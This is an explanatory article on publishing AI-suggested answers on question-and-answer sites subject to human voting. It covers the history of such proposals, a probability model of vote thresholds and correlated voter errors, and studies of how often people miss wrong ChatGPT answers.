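# AI-suggested answers checked by human votes on crowdsourced knowledge platforms

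## The proposal and the platforms it is meant for

On a question-and-answer site, people post questions and answers, and users judge the answers by voting on them. The best known is Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded in 2008 for computer programmers. It grew into Stack Exchange, a network of similar sites on subjects ranging from mathematics to handicrafts. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some users of these sites proposed that an AI system write some of the answers while people continued to judge them. Each AI answer would start as a candidate answer, meaning one the community has not yet judged, and users would vote on it as they do on answers written by people.

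### How a voting site works

A question on Stack Overflow can have any number of competing answers. Readers vote each answer up or down, and the site displays the answer's up-votes minus its down-votes as a score. In the launch announcement, *Stack Overflow Launches* (Joel on Software, 2008), Spolsky wrote that during a trial with a few hundred developers, users had promptly voted up the best answers to most questions.

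The asker may also mark one answer as accepted, which puts a green check mark beside it. Acceptance shows which answer helped the asker, which may not be the one the community scored highest. Stack Overflow once pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page but now sorts answers by score. It also awards a "Populist" badge to the author of a question's top-scoring answer if that answer has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scored above 10. Twenty-one users earned the badge in February 2026, according to Stack Overflow (2026), but it covers only the most lopsided disagreements between askers and voters.

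Votes also feed reputation, a points total that Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* describes as a rough measure of how much the community trusts a user. An answer's author gains 10 points for an up-vote and 15 for an acceptance. A down-vote on an answer takes 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter. Microsoft's *Reputation points* describes the same arrangement on the company's own question site with different weights, including 5 points for an up-vote. Points unlock privileges, including the right to vote. The traditional thresholds are 15 points for up-voting and 125 for down-voting, though Stack Overflow (2025) has added "free votes" for newcomers who have not reached them. It is therefore easier to approve of an answer than to disapprove of it, which matters once a site relies on votes to catch wrong answers. Users also elect moderators, who delete the worst posts and suspend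 people who misbehave. Under the network's philosophy, moderators intervene as little as possible and leave the ordering of answers to the voters.

Community Notes applies the same arrangement to fact-checking on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes on posts that may mislead, and other volunteers, called raters, judge the notes. X shows a note publicly if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* follows a similar rule, and Meta publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

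### The first proposals

In December 2022 Stack Overflow banned answers generated by ChatGPT. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Answers Temporarily Banned on Coding Site Stack Overflow* (2022) reported that these answers looked correct at first glance but were often wrong. The same month, a user of Meta Stack Exchange, where members discuss the Stack Exchange network, proposed that the company make a deal with OpenAI and attach one ChatGPT answer to every question, clearly marked as the work of an AI.

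The proposer expected simple questions to get an instant answer. Users would have less reason to paste in ChatGPT's text and pass it off as their own, since the official version would already be there. Readers would see the mark and know to check the answer before trusting it, and other users could write better answers by correcting the AI's. The proposer conceded in the discussion that the AI answer would often be wrong, but thought that voting, and especially editing, could turn a somewhat correct answer into a good one. Another advantage of the layout is that anyone can compare the AI answer with the human ones beside it.

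A similar idea came up on Codidact, an independent question-and-answer platform, in the thread *Should we allow answers generated by ChatGPT?* The thread began after the software community there received its first answer written mostly by ChatGPT. The opening post favoured a ban because such answers were very likely to contain subtle errors and cited no sources. One reply suggested instead that the site submit each new question to ChatGPT and insert the result, so that the community could reword the question until the AI did better. Alternatively, Codidact could create an official "ChatGPT" account, which moderators or a chosen group would use to post the AI's response. The reply argued that an official account would reduce noise by confining the AI to one place on the page, whereas a ban would tempt people to sneak AI text through and free admission would bring several ChatGPT answers to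 the same question.

The idea predates both posts. In Evorus, a 2018 research system, chatbots and paid workers suggested replies in a conversation while workers voted on them. In 2025, researchers proposed having AI write notes for Community Notes and humans rate them. Some people also do something similar on their own. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI in legal matters, found that in about 30 posts, 19.6% of the sample, people had asked an AI system a question and then brought the response to Reddit for the community to check. In an October 2026 statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community wrote that developers report coming to the site to verify AI-generated answers.

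The replies on Meta Stack Exchange were mostly hostile. One critic doubted that an official AI answer would discourage people from passing off AI answers as their own, because some questions already had several ChatGPT answers and the people posting them did not seem to care. The same critic argued that instant answers to simple questions were of little use, since the site had answered most of them years before and should point askers to the existing pages.

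The critic mainly argued that readers do not check answers, whatever the label. The example was two unrelated Windows programs, Docker and the driver manager of the hardware maker Razer, which would not run at the same time. Both contained code that originated in a Stack Overflow answer and was meant to detect whether a copy of the program was already running. The code produced the same identifier for every program, so each product detected the other as a second copy of itself. Both products included the code even though a highly upvoted comment beneath the answer pointed out the mistake. A person wrote the answer, so the episode is not evidence about AI, but it shows that a wrong answer can spread far beyond the person who asked and that a visible warning may not stop it.

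Another objection was that the proposal would fill the network with unreliable text and leave volunteers to work out what was wrong with it. One respondent first wanted to know how often ChatGPT erred on the network's questions, and suggested a way to mark an answer as incorrect, separate from the ordinary vote. A commenter had asked ChatGPT the same question twice, about a problem they knew had no workable solution, and received two different and very convincing answers. These reports describe the ChatGPT of 2022, and current systems make far fewer such mistakes. The objection about labour depends less on the model, because someone still has to find the remaining errors, which may be harder to notice when they are rarer.

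### Three jobs for a vote

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same votes for several purposes. A site may use votes to rank the answers to a question, to compare AI contributors with human ones, or to decide whether an answer appears at all. A rule that publishes or promotes a candidate answer only if its votes pass a threshold is called a vote filter.

Ranking is the original use of votes and the least demanding, since voters only need to prefer better answers to worse ones. *AgentPanel* (2026) describes a question site for scientific research on which AI agents write most of the discussion. By July 2026 it had 284 human users and 467 agents, and the agents had posted 26,276 top-level answers. That is too many for anyone to read, and the paper suggests that the site's roughly 53,000 up-votes help people navigate and select. This comes to only about two up-votes for each of the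 agents' top-level answers, which is little to base a ranking on, but a poor ranking only wastes some of a reader's time.

Filtering answers requires more of voters than ranking them, because voters must judge whether an answer is good enough, not just whether it is better than another. They can get this wrong even when they order the answers correctly. Suppose a question has three answers, all wrong, and voters rank them perfectly, giving the least wrong answer a score of 9 and the others 4 and 1. A filter that publishes anything scoring 3 or more would still let through two wrong answers, each of them a false acceptance.

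Comparing AI with people is even harder, partly because a good filter can distort the comparison. Suppose an AI system writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and the filter publishes 30, all of them right. Human answers on the same site are published without a filter, and 80% of them are right. A reader who sees only the published answers will think the AI makes no mistakes and is more reliable than people, although it was right half as often. Timing can also distort the comparison. An AI answer that arrives within seconds may be seen by 400 readers and get 20 up-votes, while a human answer posted that evening is seen by 100 readers and gets 10. The AI answer has twice as many up-votes, although only 5% of its readers voted for it, compared with 10% for the human answer.

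Voters may react to an answer's author as well as its text. *Among the Machines* (Murgia and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Stack Overflow with a bot that answered questions about error messages from git, a program for tracking changes to code. The bot posed as a human in the first run and revealed that it was a machine in the second. It worked identically in both runs but drew quite different reactions. *MSRBot* (2019), a later paper on bots for programmers, notes that the bot performed well but met adoption problems once people found out what it was. A gap in scores between labelled AI answers and human answers therefore does not necessarily reflect a gap in quality.

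### Where the designs differ

A platform that wants people to vote on AI answers has to decide whether to publish them before or after the vote. Under the 2022 Meta Stack Exchange proposal, the AI answer would appear at once and people would vote on it afterwards. In Stack Exchange's own later experiment, Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* (2025), the AI answer starts out private. Selected users can verify and edit it, and it becomes public, under an account named "Answer Bot", only after enough of them have verified it and its score is positive. Publishing at once exposes readers to every error until people have voted. Keeping the answer private first protects readers from those errors, but they have to wait for an answer that the 2022 proposal promised instantly.

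Whether to label AI-suggested answers is a separate choice. A label warns readers, but it may also change how people vote. Omitting it does not reliably hide the source. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants correctly identified the machine-written answer 80.75% of the time. Without a label, some voters may guess that a machine wrote the answer while others do not, which would make the votes harder to interpret than if all voters knew the source or none did.

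Proposals differ on who should judge the answers. Answer Assistant required voters to have 50 reputation points, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, well above the 15 needed for an ordinary up-vote. A member of a bioinformatics forum suggested in December 2022 that the asker alone should decide. The site would show ChatGPT's answer in a pop-up window, and if the asker clicked "yes", the question would be posted with that answer already marked as accepted. Others objected that beginners are the least able to tell whether an answer is right. The proposer replied that they could run the code and look at the output, which is a fair reply for a question about merging two tables but fails for one about how to design an experiment, where a bad answer produces a plausible result and no error message.

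AI systems might vote as well. Stack Overflow for Agents is a test version of a site where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions, according to a Stack Overflow description quoted by Slashdot. More judges would ease the burden on volunteers, if the AI judges look for the same things as the human ones. *HybridQuestion* (2026) offers a little evidence on whether they do. Its organisers had professors and AI agents vote on lists of past scientific breakthroughs and of important open questions. Both groups gave their highest vote count to the same past breakthrough, a result on reasoning in AI models. An open question about common standards for evaluating AI received seven votes from the human experts and none from the agents. These are two striking cases from a shortlist of 30, and neither list has a correct answer to check against, but they are a reason to count human and AI votes separately.

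Finally, a platform must decide what to do with rejected answers. It can delete them, hide them, leave them at the bottom of the page with a negative score, or let users correct them. A commenter on the 2022 proposal pointed to Reddit bots that delete their own posts when users down-vote them. This keeps the page clean, but unless the operator retains a copy, nobody can later check how many correct answers voters rejected. The proposer also wanted ChatGPT to write a new answer whenever OpenAI improved the model. Any votes carried over from the old answer would then count toward text that no voter had read.

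### One question under two designs

A hypothetical example shows why these choices matter. A beginning Python programmer has a table of numbers, stored as a list of rows, and asks how to copy it so that changes to the copy don't affect the original. The AI system recommends Python's ordinary command for copying a list. This answer is wrong, but the error is easy to miss. The command makes a new outer list but reuses the old rows, so adding a row to the copy doesn't affect the original, but changing a number in an existing row changes it in both tables. The right answer is a deep copy, which duplicates the rows too.

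Suppose first that the site publishes the AI's answer at once, with a label, and lets anyone with 15 points up-vote it. The answer appears within seconds. The asker adds a row to the copy, sees that the original has not changed, and accepts the answer. Three passing readers up-vote it. The next morning an experienced user changes a number inside a row, discovers the fault, down-votes the answer and posts the deep copy, which collects six up-votes over the following week. The votes now rank the right answer first, by 6 to 2, but the wrong one still carries the asker's check mark, and everyone who visited on the first day saw only the wrong answer.

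Suppose the site hides the AI answer until three users with at least 50 points have voted and the score is positive. The asker, who is new, cannot see it and waits. Two reviewers read the code, recognise a familiar command and up-vote. The third tests the code by changing a number inside a row, then down-votes. The score is +1, and the site publishes a wrong answer that now has the community's approval. If one of the first two had run the same test, the score would have been −1 and the answer would have stayed hidden. A correct answer would also have stayed hidden if only two reviewers had voted that week, however sure they were.

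## When voting can separate right answers from wrong ones: the theory

In the example of the copied table, a vote of two to one published a wrong answer. How often a site should expect this depends on how good the AI's answers are, how likely voters are to approve right and wrong ones, and how many people vote. A small probability model relates these quantities to the quality of the answers the site publishes.

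### The model

Suppose every candidate answer is either right or wrong. The base rate, p, is the share that are right before anyone votes. A voter approves a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Each answer gets n votes, voters don't influence one another, and the filter publishes the answer if at least k voters approve it. In *CrowdScreen*, Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues used almost the same model to decide how many people to ask whether, say, a photograph shows a scientist. They kept separate rates for the two kinds of mistake because, in their experience with paid online workers, these could differ greatly.

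Let p = 0.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, with five voters and simple majority rule, so k = 3. The chance that exactly three of the five approve a right answer is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², because there are ten ways to choose the three. Adding the chances of four and five approvals gives the chance that a majority approves a right answer, 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421. For a wrong answer, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.6 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.3174.

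Out of 1,000 candidate answers, 700 are right and the filter publishes about 659 of them. It also publishes 95 of the 300 wrong ones. Precision, the share of published answers that are right, is therefore 659 out of 754, or 87%. If A is the chance that a right answer passes the filter and B the chance that a wrong one does, Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

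Increasing the number of voters to 15, with eight approvals required, raises precision to 92%, with 697 right answers and 64 wrong ones published. It also reduces false rejections, the right answers that fail the filter, from 41 to 3.

The AI's base rate of correct answers matters as much as the voters do. With the same five voters, precision would be 56% if the AI were right only 30% of the time, and 98% if it were right 95% of the time. A low error rate among a site's published answers could therefore reflect either careful voters or a good AI.

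The formula also shows how much each vote changes the odds that an answer is right. Before anyone votes, those odds are 7 to 3. Each approval multiplies them by a/b, which is 2 here, and each disapproval multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is one third. A disapproval is stronger evidence than an approval because these voters approve rather easily. As a result, two answers with the same score can have very different chances of being right. An answer with two up-votes and one down-vote has a score of +1 and a 76% chance of being right. An answer with eight up-votes and seven down-votes has the same score but only a 21% chance.

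The score is enough by itself only when voters reject wrong answers as reliably as they approve right ones, so that b = 1 − a. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through this symmetrical case, in which only the difference between the two counts matters.

### Convincing wrong answers and the choice of threshold

If the wrong answers are more convincing, so that b = 0.6, and everything else stays the same, precision under majority rule falls slightly as votes are added, from 76% with five voters to 75% with 15.

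A narrow majority can approve an answer even when the votes make it less likely to be right. With b = 0.6, an approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 4/3, while a disapproval halves them. A three-to-two vote in favor therefore lowers the chance that the answer is right from 70% to 58%, but the filter still publishes it. As more people vote, approval settles near 80% for right answers and near 60% for wrong ones. Since both rates are above half, the filter publishes everything once enough people vote, and precision falls back to the base rate of 70%.

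Raising the threshold fixes this. If the site requires 70% approval, right answers still tend to pass and wrong ones tend to fail, and more votes make both outcomes more certain.

| Votes per answer | b = 0.4, simple majority | b = 0.6, simple majority | b = 0.6, at least 70% approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 76% | 84% |
| 15 | 92% | 75% | 90% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% | 99% |

The stricter rule rejects many right answers when few people vote. It rejects 26% of right answers with five voters, 16% with 15, and less than 1% with 101.

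The filter therefore needs a threshold between b and a. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, make this point about groups in general, from animals watching for predators to doctors screening for disease. They also show why it isn't enough for voters to be competent on average. In the example with b = 0.6, a voter judges 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones correctly. The majority approves every wrong answer, even though each voter is correct 68% of the time overall.

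The threshold can also be too high. If voters approve 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, majority rule would reject nearly everything as votes accumulate. A threshold of 25% would work well, even though it would mean publishing answers that most voters disapproved of.

Where the threshold should sit within the gap depends on how bad each error is. In the earlier example with b = 0.4 and five voters, an answer approved three to two has a 67% chance of being right, and one approved four to one has a 93% chance. If publishing a wrong answer is as bad as withholding a right one, the site should publish at three to two. If it is four times as bad, the site should publish only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right, and so should require four approvals. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove in general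 that the best threshold never gets looser as false acceptances become more harmful.

Question sites tend to use a score rather than a percentage, and if voting never closes, wrong answers can eventually reach the required score. If a site publishes an answer as soon as its score reaches +3 and b = 0.4, a wrong answer's score drifts downward but still has a (0.4/0.6)³ chance, about 30%, of ever reaching +3. Every right answer gets there eventually, so precision ends up at 89%. With b = 0.6, a wrong answer's score drifts upward, so every wrong answer will reach +3 if enough people vote, and requiring +10 or +50 would only delay this.

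Human data from medicine support the threshold condition. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists, who each decided independently whether to recall the patient for more tests. A single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the patients with cancer and 33.6% of those without. These rates correspond to a and b, with "recall" in place of "approve". The researchers drew random groups, set the threshold using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five could either raise the first rate to 86.1% or cut the second to 22.6%, in each case leaving the other rate about the same.

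This improvement is real but well short of what the simple model predicts. A simple majority of five independent voters with those average rates would recall 91% of the patients with cancer and 21% of those without, improving both rates at once. The gains in the study also levelled off at about nine radiologists. Some mammograms are hard for everyone, so a second reader often repeats the first reader's mistake.

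### Condorcet's theorem and voters who err together

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Karge (2026) lists its assumptions in *Bridging Dependence*: there are exactly two options and each voter picks one, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and none is influenced by the others or by any outside factor. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The filter model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 is a case of this theorem, since each voter then judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

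Independence is the assumption that fails most often, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still vote alike because they share sources of information and have similar habits of thought. The two reviewers who approved the wrong copying command could have done so without seeing each other's votes, since both had probably used the command many times on simple lists, where it works.

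The entry also describes a dilemma in trying to rescue the theorem. One can restore independence by considering only cases in which the voters face the same circumstances, such as the same misleading tutorial. But in some of those circumstances most voters will be wrong, and then the competence assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest version that still holds, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Even this requires voters to be competent more often than not. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, found in a different model that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make its decisions worse up to a certain size and improve them only beyond it.

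The effect of correlated errors can be measured by how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. If the average correlation between two voters' errors is r, the usual formula for n voters is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI models judging how pairs of sentences relate. On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators scored higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, although the answers counted as correct there were the majority view of human annotators.

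Correlation between judgements reduces our confidence in unanimous votes the most. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million questions if their judgements are independent, but on about 1.5% of questions if their judgements are moderately correlated.

Li and Hai derive the error that remains however many people vote. In their model a voter's judgement has a part common to all voters and a part of the voter's own, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the common part. If each voter is right with probability q, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

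Φ(−Φ⁻¹(q) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 12%. A single voter would be wrong 20% of the time, so an unlimited supply of further voters removes less than half of the error.

Li and Hai tested the model on 174,384 votes by 28 AI models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Setting the threshold by how harmful each of the two errors is, rather than using a majority, accounted for 82% of the improvement. The other 18% came from allowing for correlation when choosing the threshold. If human voters behave similarly, a site that has only ever used a simple majority should reconsider its threshold before trying anything more elaborate.

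A further source of correlation is a person whom others copy, perhaps a user with a very high reputation who comments early. In the standard model of this, each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Suppose the leader endorses a wrong answer. Its approval rate rises from b to (1 − π)b + π. If the leader condemns a right answer, its approval rate falls from a to (1 − π)a. A threshold can still separate the two only if

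π < (a − b) / (1 + a − b)

Karge gives a limit of the same form for votes among several alternatives. With a = 0.8, the limit is 29% when b = 0.4 and 17% when b = 0.6. Karge shows that when the leader is no more accurate than the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². Copying 29% of the time therefore produces a correlation of only about 0.08, which an analyst might dismiss as negligible.

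### The ceiling set by shared blind spots

The simplest kind of common error is a wrong answer that fools everybody. Return to the example with p = 0.7 and suppose that a quarter of the wrong answers are of this kind. Out of 1,000 candidate answers, 75 are wrong and pass any threshold. Even if the filter publishes all 700 right answers and catches the other 225 wrong ones, precision is 700 out of 775, or about 90%. If s is the share of wrong answers that fool everyone, the ceiling is

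p / (p + (1 − p)s)

The number of voters does not appear in this formula. The ceiling is the same even if these wrong answers don't win unanimous approval, as long as voters approve them at the same rate as right answers. No rule that uses only the votes can exceed it.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved the corresponding result for juries. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror sees the same hair and draws the same reasonable conclusion. The version published in 2004 adds that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, a question site with a ceiling of 90% cannot reach 95%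 precision by adding voters.

A small trial could easily miss the ceiling on precision. Suppose voters always approve a quarter of the wrong answers and approve each of the other wrong answers 20% of the time. The average approval rate for wrong answers is then 40%, as in the first example. With five votes per answer, majority rule gives a precision of 88%, against 87% when errors are independent. With 15 votes, precision is 90%, against 92% for independent errors. The difference becomes clear only with many more votes, because precision stays at 90% in this example but approaches 100% when errors are independent. A researcher who measured only average approval would greatly overestimate the benefit of adding voters.

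In this version of the example, unanimous approval even counts as evidence against an answer. Fifteen voters who each approve a right answer 80% of the time will all approve it only 3.5% of the time, while a wrong answer that fools everyone always gets all 15 approvals. An answer with 15 approvals and no disapprovals therefore has about a 25% chance of being right. The numbers are extreme, but Li and Hai point out that in their model, too, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote when voters err together more on bad cases than on good ones.

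Better AI raises the ceiling only if the share of its errors that voters cannot detect does not grow too quickly. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, but the share of errors that fool everyone rises from 25% to 75%. The ceiling then rises from 90% to 92%. Publishing every answer without a vote would give 90%, so the volunteers' work would add at most two percentage points. Experiments that measure a and b directly could show whether errors do become harder to spot in this way.

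A site needs new evidence to raise the ceiling any other way. In the copying example, the third reviewer learned something by changing a number inside a row, and a hundred more people reading the code without running it might not have learned it. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, as the bridging algorithm of Community Notes does, can remove errors that only one camp makes, but not errors that both make.

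### Voters who choose, and voters who follow

The model assumes that every answer has n voters and that all of them vote. On a real site, people choose which answers to read and whether to vote, which can change a and b considerably. Suppose ten people read a wrong answer and four of them believe it. Three of those four up-vote it, but only two of the other six down-vote it, because the rest would lose a point for down-voting or haven't earned the right to. As a result, 60% of the votes are up-votes, although only 40% of readers believed the answer.

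The same habits would raise a right answer's approval from 80% to 90%. A threshold between 60% and 90% would still separate right answers from wrong ones, but a simple majority would not. The relevant approval rates are therefore those among people who choose to vote, which may differ greatly from the rates in an experiment where everyone must give a verdict.

Self-selection can also help, if people mostly vote on subjects they know. Adding less competent voters can make the result less accurate. If four voters who are each right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 95% of the time, and all five votes count equally, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. A site can restrict who votes or give some votes more weight, but it then has fewer votes or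 must find out who the good voters are.

People also see how others have voted. In the basic model that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, people act one after another, and each has a private clue that is right with probability q. The first person follows their clue. If the second makes the same choice, a sensible third person will join them even if their own clue disagrees, because two earlier choices outweigh one clue. The fourth person knows that the third would have made this choice regardless of their clue, so they learn nothing from it and are in the same position as the third. In the resulting information cascade, everyone from then on follows the earlier choices, and nobody's private knowledge reaches the group.

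The two possibilities are equally likely at the start, and the chance that the cascade settles on the correct one is

q(q + 1) / (2(1 − q + q²))

For q = 0.7 this is 75%. A majority of three people voting secretly would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of 15 would be right 95% of the time. Under these assumptions, an endless line of people voting publicly is less reliable than three people voting secretly. One public piece of evidence, such as a comment showing that the code fails, can break a cascade.

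Real voters do not reason this precisely, and they can see the answer as well as its score. But *Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) modelled votes on more than 80 Stack Exchange forums as self-reinforcing and dependent on where an answer appears. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that simple cues, such as an answer's position and relative length, explain Stack Exchange users' votes better as a question gathers more answers. Experiments on herding give more direct evidence of how far early votes sway later ones.

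Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges would not follow their elders. A website can go further by hiding the score until a person has voted.

### How many answers a site can judge

Votes are also scarce. If a community casts 1,000 votes a day on AI answers and each answer needs five, it can judge 200 answers a day, however many the AI posts. If the AI posts 2,000 a day, the backlog grows by 1,800 a day. A platform that hides unjudged answers then keeps the correct ones in the backlog from readers, just as if voters had rejected them.

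When each answer needs more votes, the community can judge fewer answers. With p = 0.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the community publishes about 132 right and 19 wrong answers a day if each answer gets five votes. With 15 votes each, it can judge only 66 answers a day, and it publishes about 46 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Precision is higher, but readers get roughly a third as many right answers. Which is better again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

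A site can check more answers with the same number of votes if it stops asking once the result is settled. Parameswaran and colleagues study such rules, including one that stops at four approvals or four disapprovals and so uses between four and seven votes. In the five-voter example, a site can stop at three of either. It makes the same decisions but uses an average of 3.8 votes per answer, so 1,000 votes cover about 266 answers instead of 200. Parameswaran and colleagues also distinguish between limiting the error on every item and limiting it across the whole collection. The second takes fewer votes because the site can give up on a few items where voters remain divided, but it is a poor policy if one bad answer could injure someone.

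These figures assume that the site can direct votes to the answers that need them. When people vote where they please, a popular question may collect 80 votes while dozens of others get one or none. Even if votes were spread equally, each AI answer on AgentPanel would get only about two up-votes. In the example, requiring two approvals from two voters gives 90% precision but rejects 36% of the right answers.

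### Conditions a platform can test

To test any of this, a site needs a sample of candidate answers, including rejected and unjudged ones, whose correctness it has established by some means other than the votes. It can then check the following:

- **A gap between a and b.** In the votes people actually cast, the approval rate for right answers should be clearly higher than the rate for wrong ones. The site should measure this separately for different subjects, since errors are easier to catch in some than in others.
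- **A threshold inside the gap.** A new AI model can change b without any change in the voters, so the site has to repeat the measurement when it changes the model.
- **Few errors that fool everyone.** If voters erred independently and b were 0.4, only about 1% of wrong answers would win five approvals out of five. A much higher figure means that some wrong answers fool most voters, and that extra votes will achieve less than the simple model predicts.
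- **Little copying.** The site can hide the score from a random half of voters and compare how the two halves vote on the same wrong answers.
- **A gain over the base rate.** Published answers should be right more often than the full set of candidates, by enough to justify the voters' time and the right answers lost.
- **Enough votes.** The number of new candidate answers per day, multiplied by the votes each one needs, should not exceed the number of votes that people cast on them.

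## Experiments on whether people can spot wrong AI answers

Researchers can estimate how often voters approve right and wrong answers by showing people AI answers that someone has already checked. The experiment closest to voting on a question site used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so its figures for the AI's accuracy are out of date. Its findings about the people judging the answers are more likely to still hold.

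### ChatGPT's answers to programmers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared each answer with the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The error rate was 58% on the least viewed questions and 45% on the most popular ones, so errors were most common where a site has the fewest readers to vote on answers.

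Few of the errors were obvious. ChatGPT had misunderstood the question in 54% of the wrong answers. Of the errors in its code, 48% were logic errors and only 2% were syntax errors.

The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human one in random order, with identical formatting. They could search the web and run code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant rated the answers to about five questions in 20 minutes, producing 56 pairs of ratings in total.

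Participants rated the correctness of human answers at 4.41 on average and ChatGPT's at 3.21, on a five-point scale. They could tell the two apart to some degree, but they failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of cases, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers were wrong.

Five of the eight ChatGPT answers, or 62.5%, were wrong, so participants choosing at random would also have tended to prefer wrong ones. They preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times, so the gap between 62.5% and the observed 77% amounts to about three answers. Still, there is no sign that the ChatGPT answers they preferred were more likely to be right than the others.

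In the filter model, the 39% is a rough estimate of b, the chance that a voter approves a wrong answer. If the ratings were spread evenly over the eight questions, the estimate rests on about 35 judgements, and with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 55%. The study does not report how often participants rejected ChatGPT's right answers, so the gap between a and b cannot be calculated from it.

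A second experiment from the same year found a lower error rate. In *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had seven programmers judge answers to 40 questions about Python and Java. The programmers reported factual errors in 27% of GPT-3.5's answers and 2% of the human answers. They thought 52% of the AI answers and 84% of the human answers fully addressed the question. The comparison was biased towards the human answers because the researchers used only those that the asker had accepted.

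The 27% also counts only the errors that the judges noticed, and the answers may have contained more. If they missed wrong answers as often as the Purdue participants did, the true share would be about 45%, much closer to the 52% in the Purdue audit. A site that estimates its error rate from mistakes that ordinary users report would underestimate it in the same way.

### Time, knowledge and style

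Checking an answer properly takes far longer than most voters are likely to spend. The Purdue audit took 216 person-hours, or about 25 minutes per answer. In Hasan, Hasan and colleagues' *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms* (2024), an experienced programmer spent 140 hours on 200 questions, or 42 minutes each. The 12 Purdue participants spent about two minutes per answer. None of these studies gave some judges more time than others, so they don't show how many more errors the participants would have found with more time.

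Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people spot errors. Six of the 12 participants said they had missed errors because they lacked expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. With so few participants, the researchers could have detected only a very large effect.

Expertise matters on harder material. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page that experts with PhDs get 65% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with web access. These people were answering questions, not judging answers, but someone who can't find the right answer with a search engine will often struggle to recognise a wrong one.

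A well-written answer can persuade readers even when it is wrong. Seven of the Purdue participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. ChatGPT wrote more formally and confidently than human answerers and warned less often about side effects. A study of newer models, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and that fluent prose and citations could mask factual errors. Citations help readers avoid such errors only if someone opens the sources and checks that they support the claims.

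Length is an especially poor guide to who wrote an answer. ChatGPT's answers were longer than the human ones on average in the Purdue sample, but about half as long in the sample Xu and colleagues used.

The AI answers were unlabelled in both experiments, but most participants identified them. The judges in Xu and colleagues' study did so for 86% of questions, slightly more often than the Purdue participants. The ratings may therefore reflect distrust of ChatGPT as well as the quality of the text. To isolate the effect of a label, researchers would have to show all the judges the same answer but label it for only half of them, which neither team did.

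### Rarer and subtler errors

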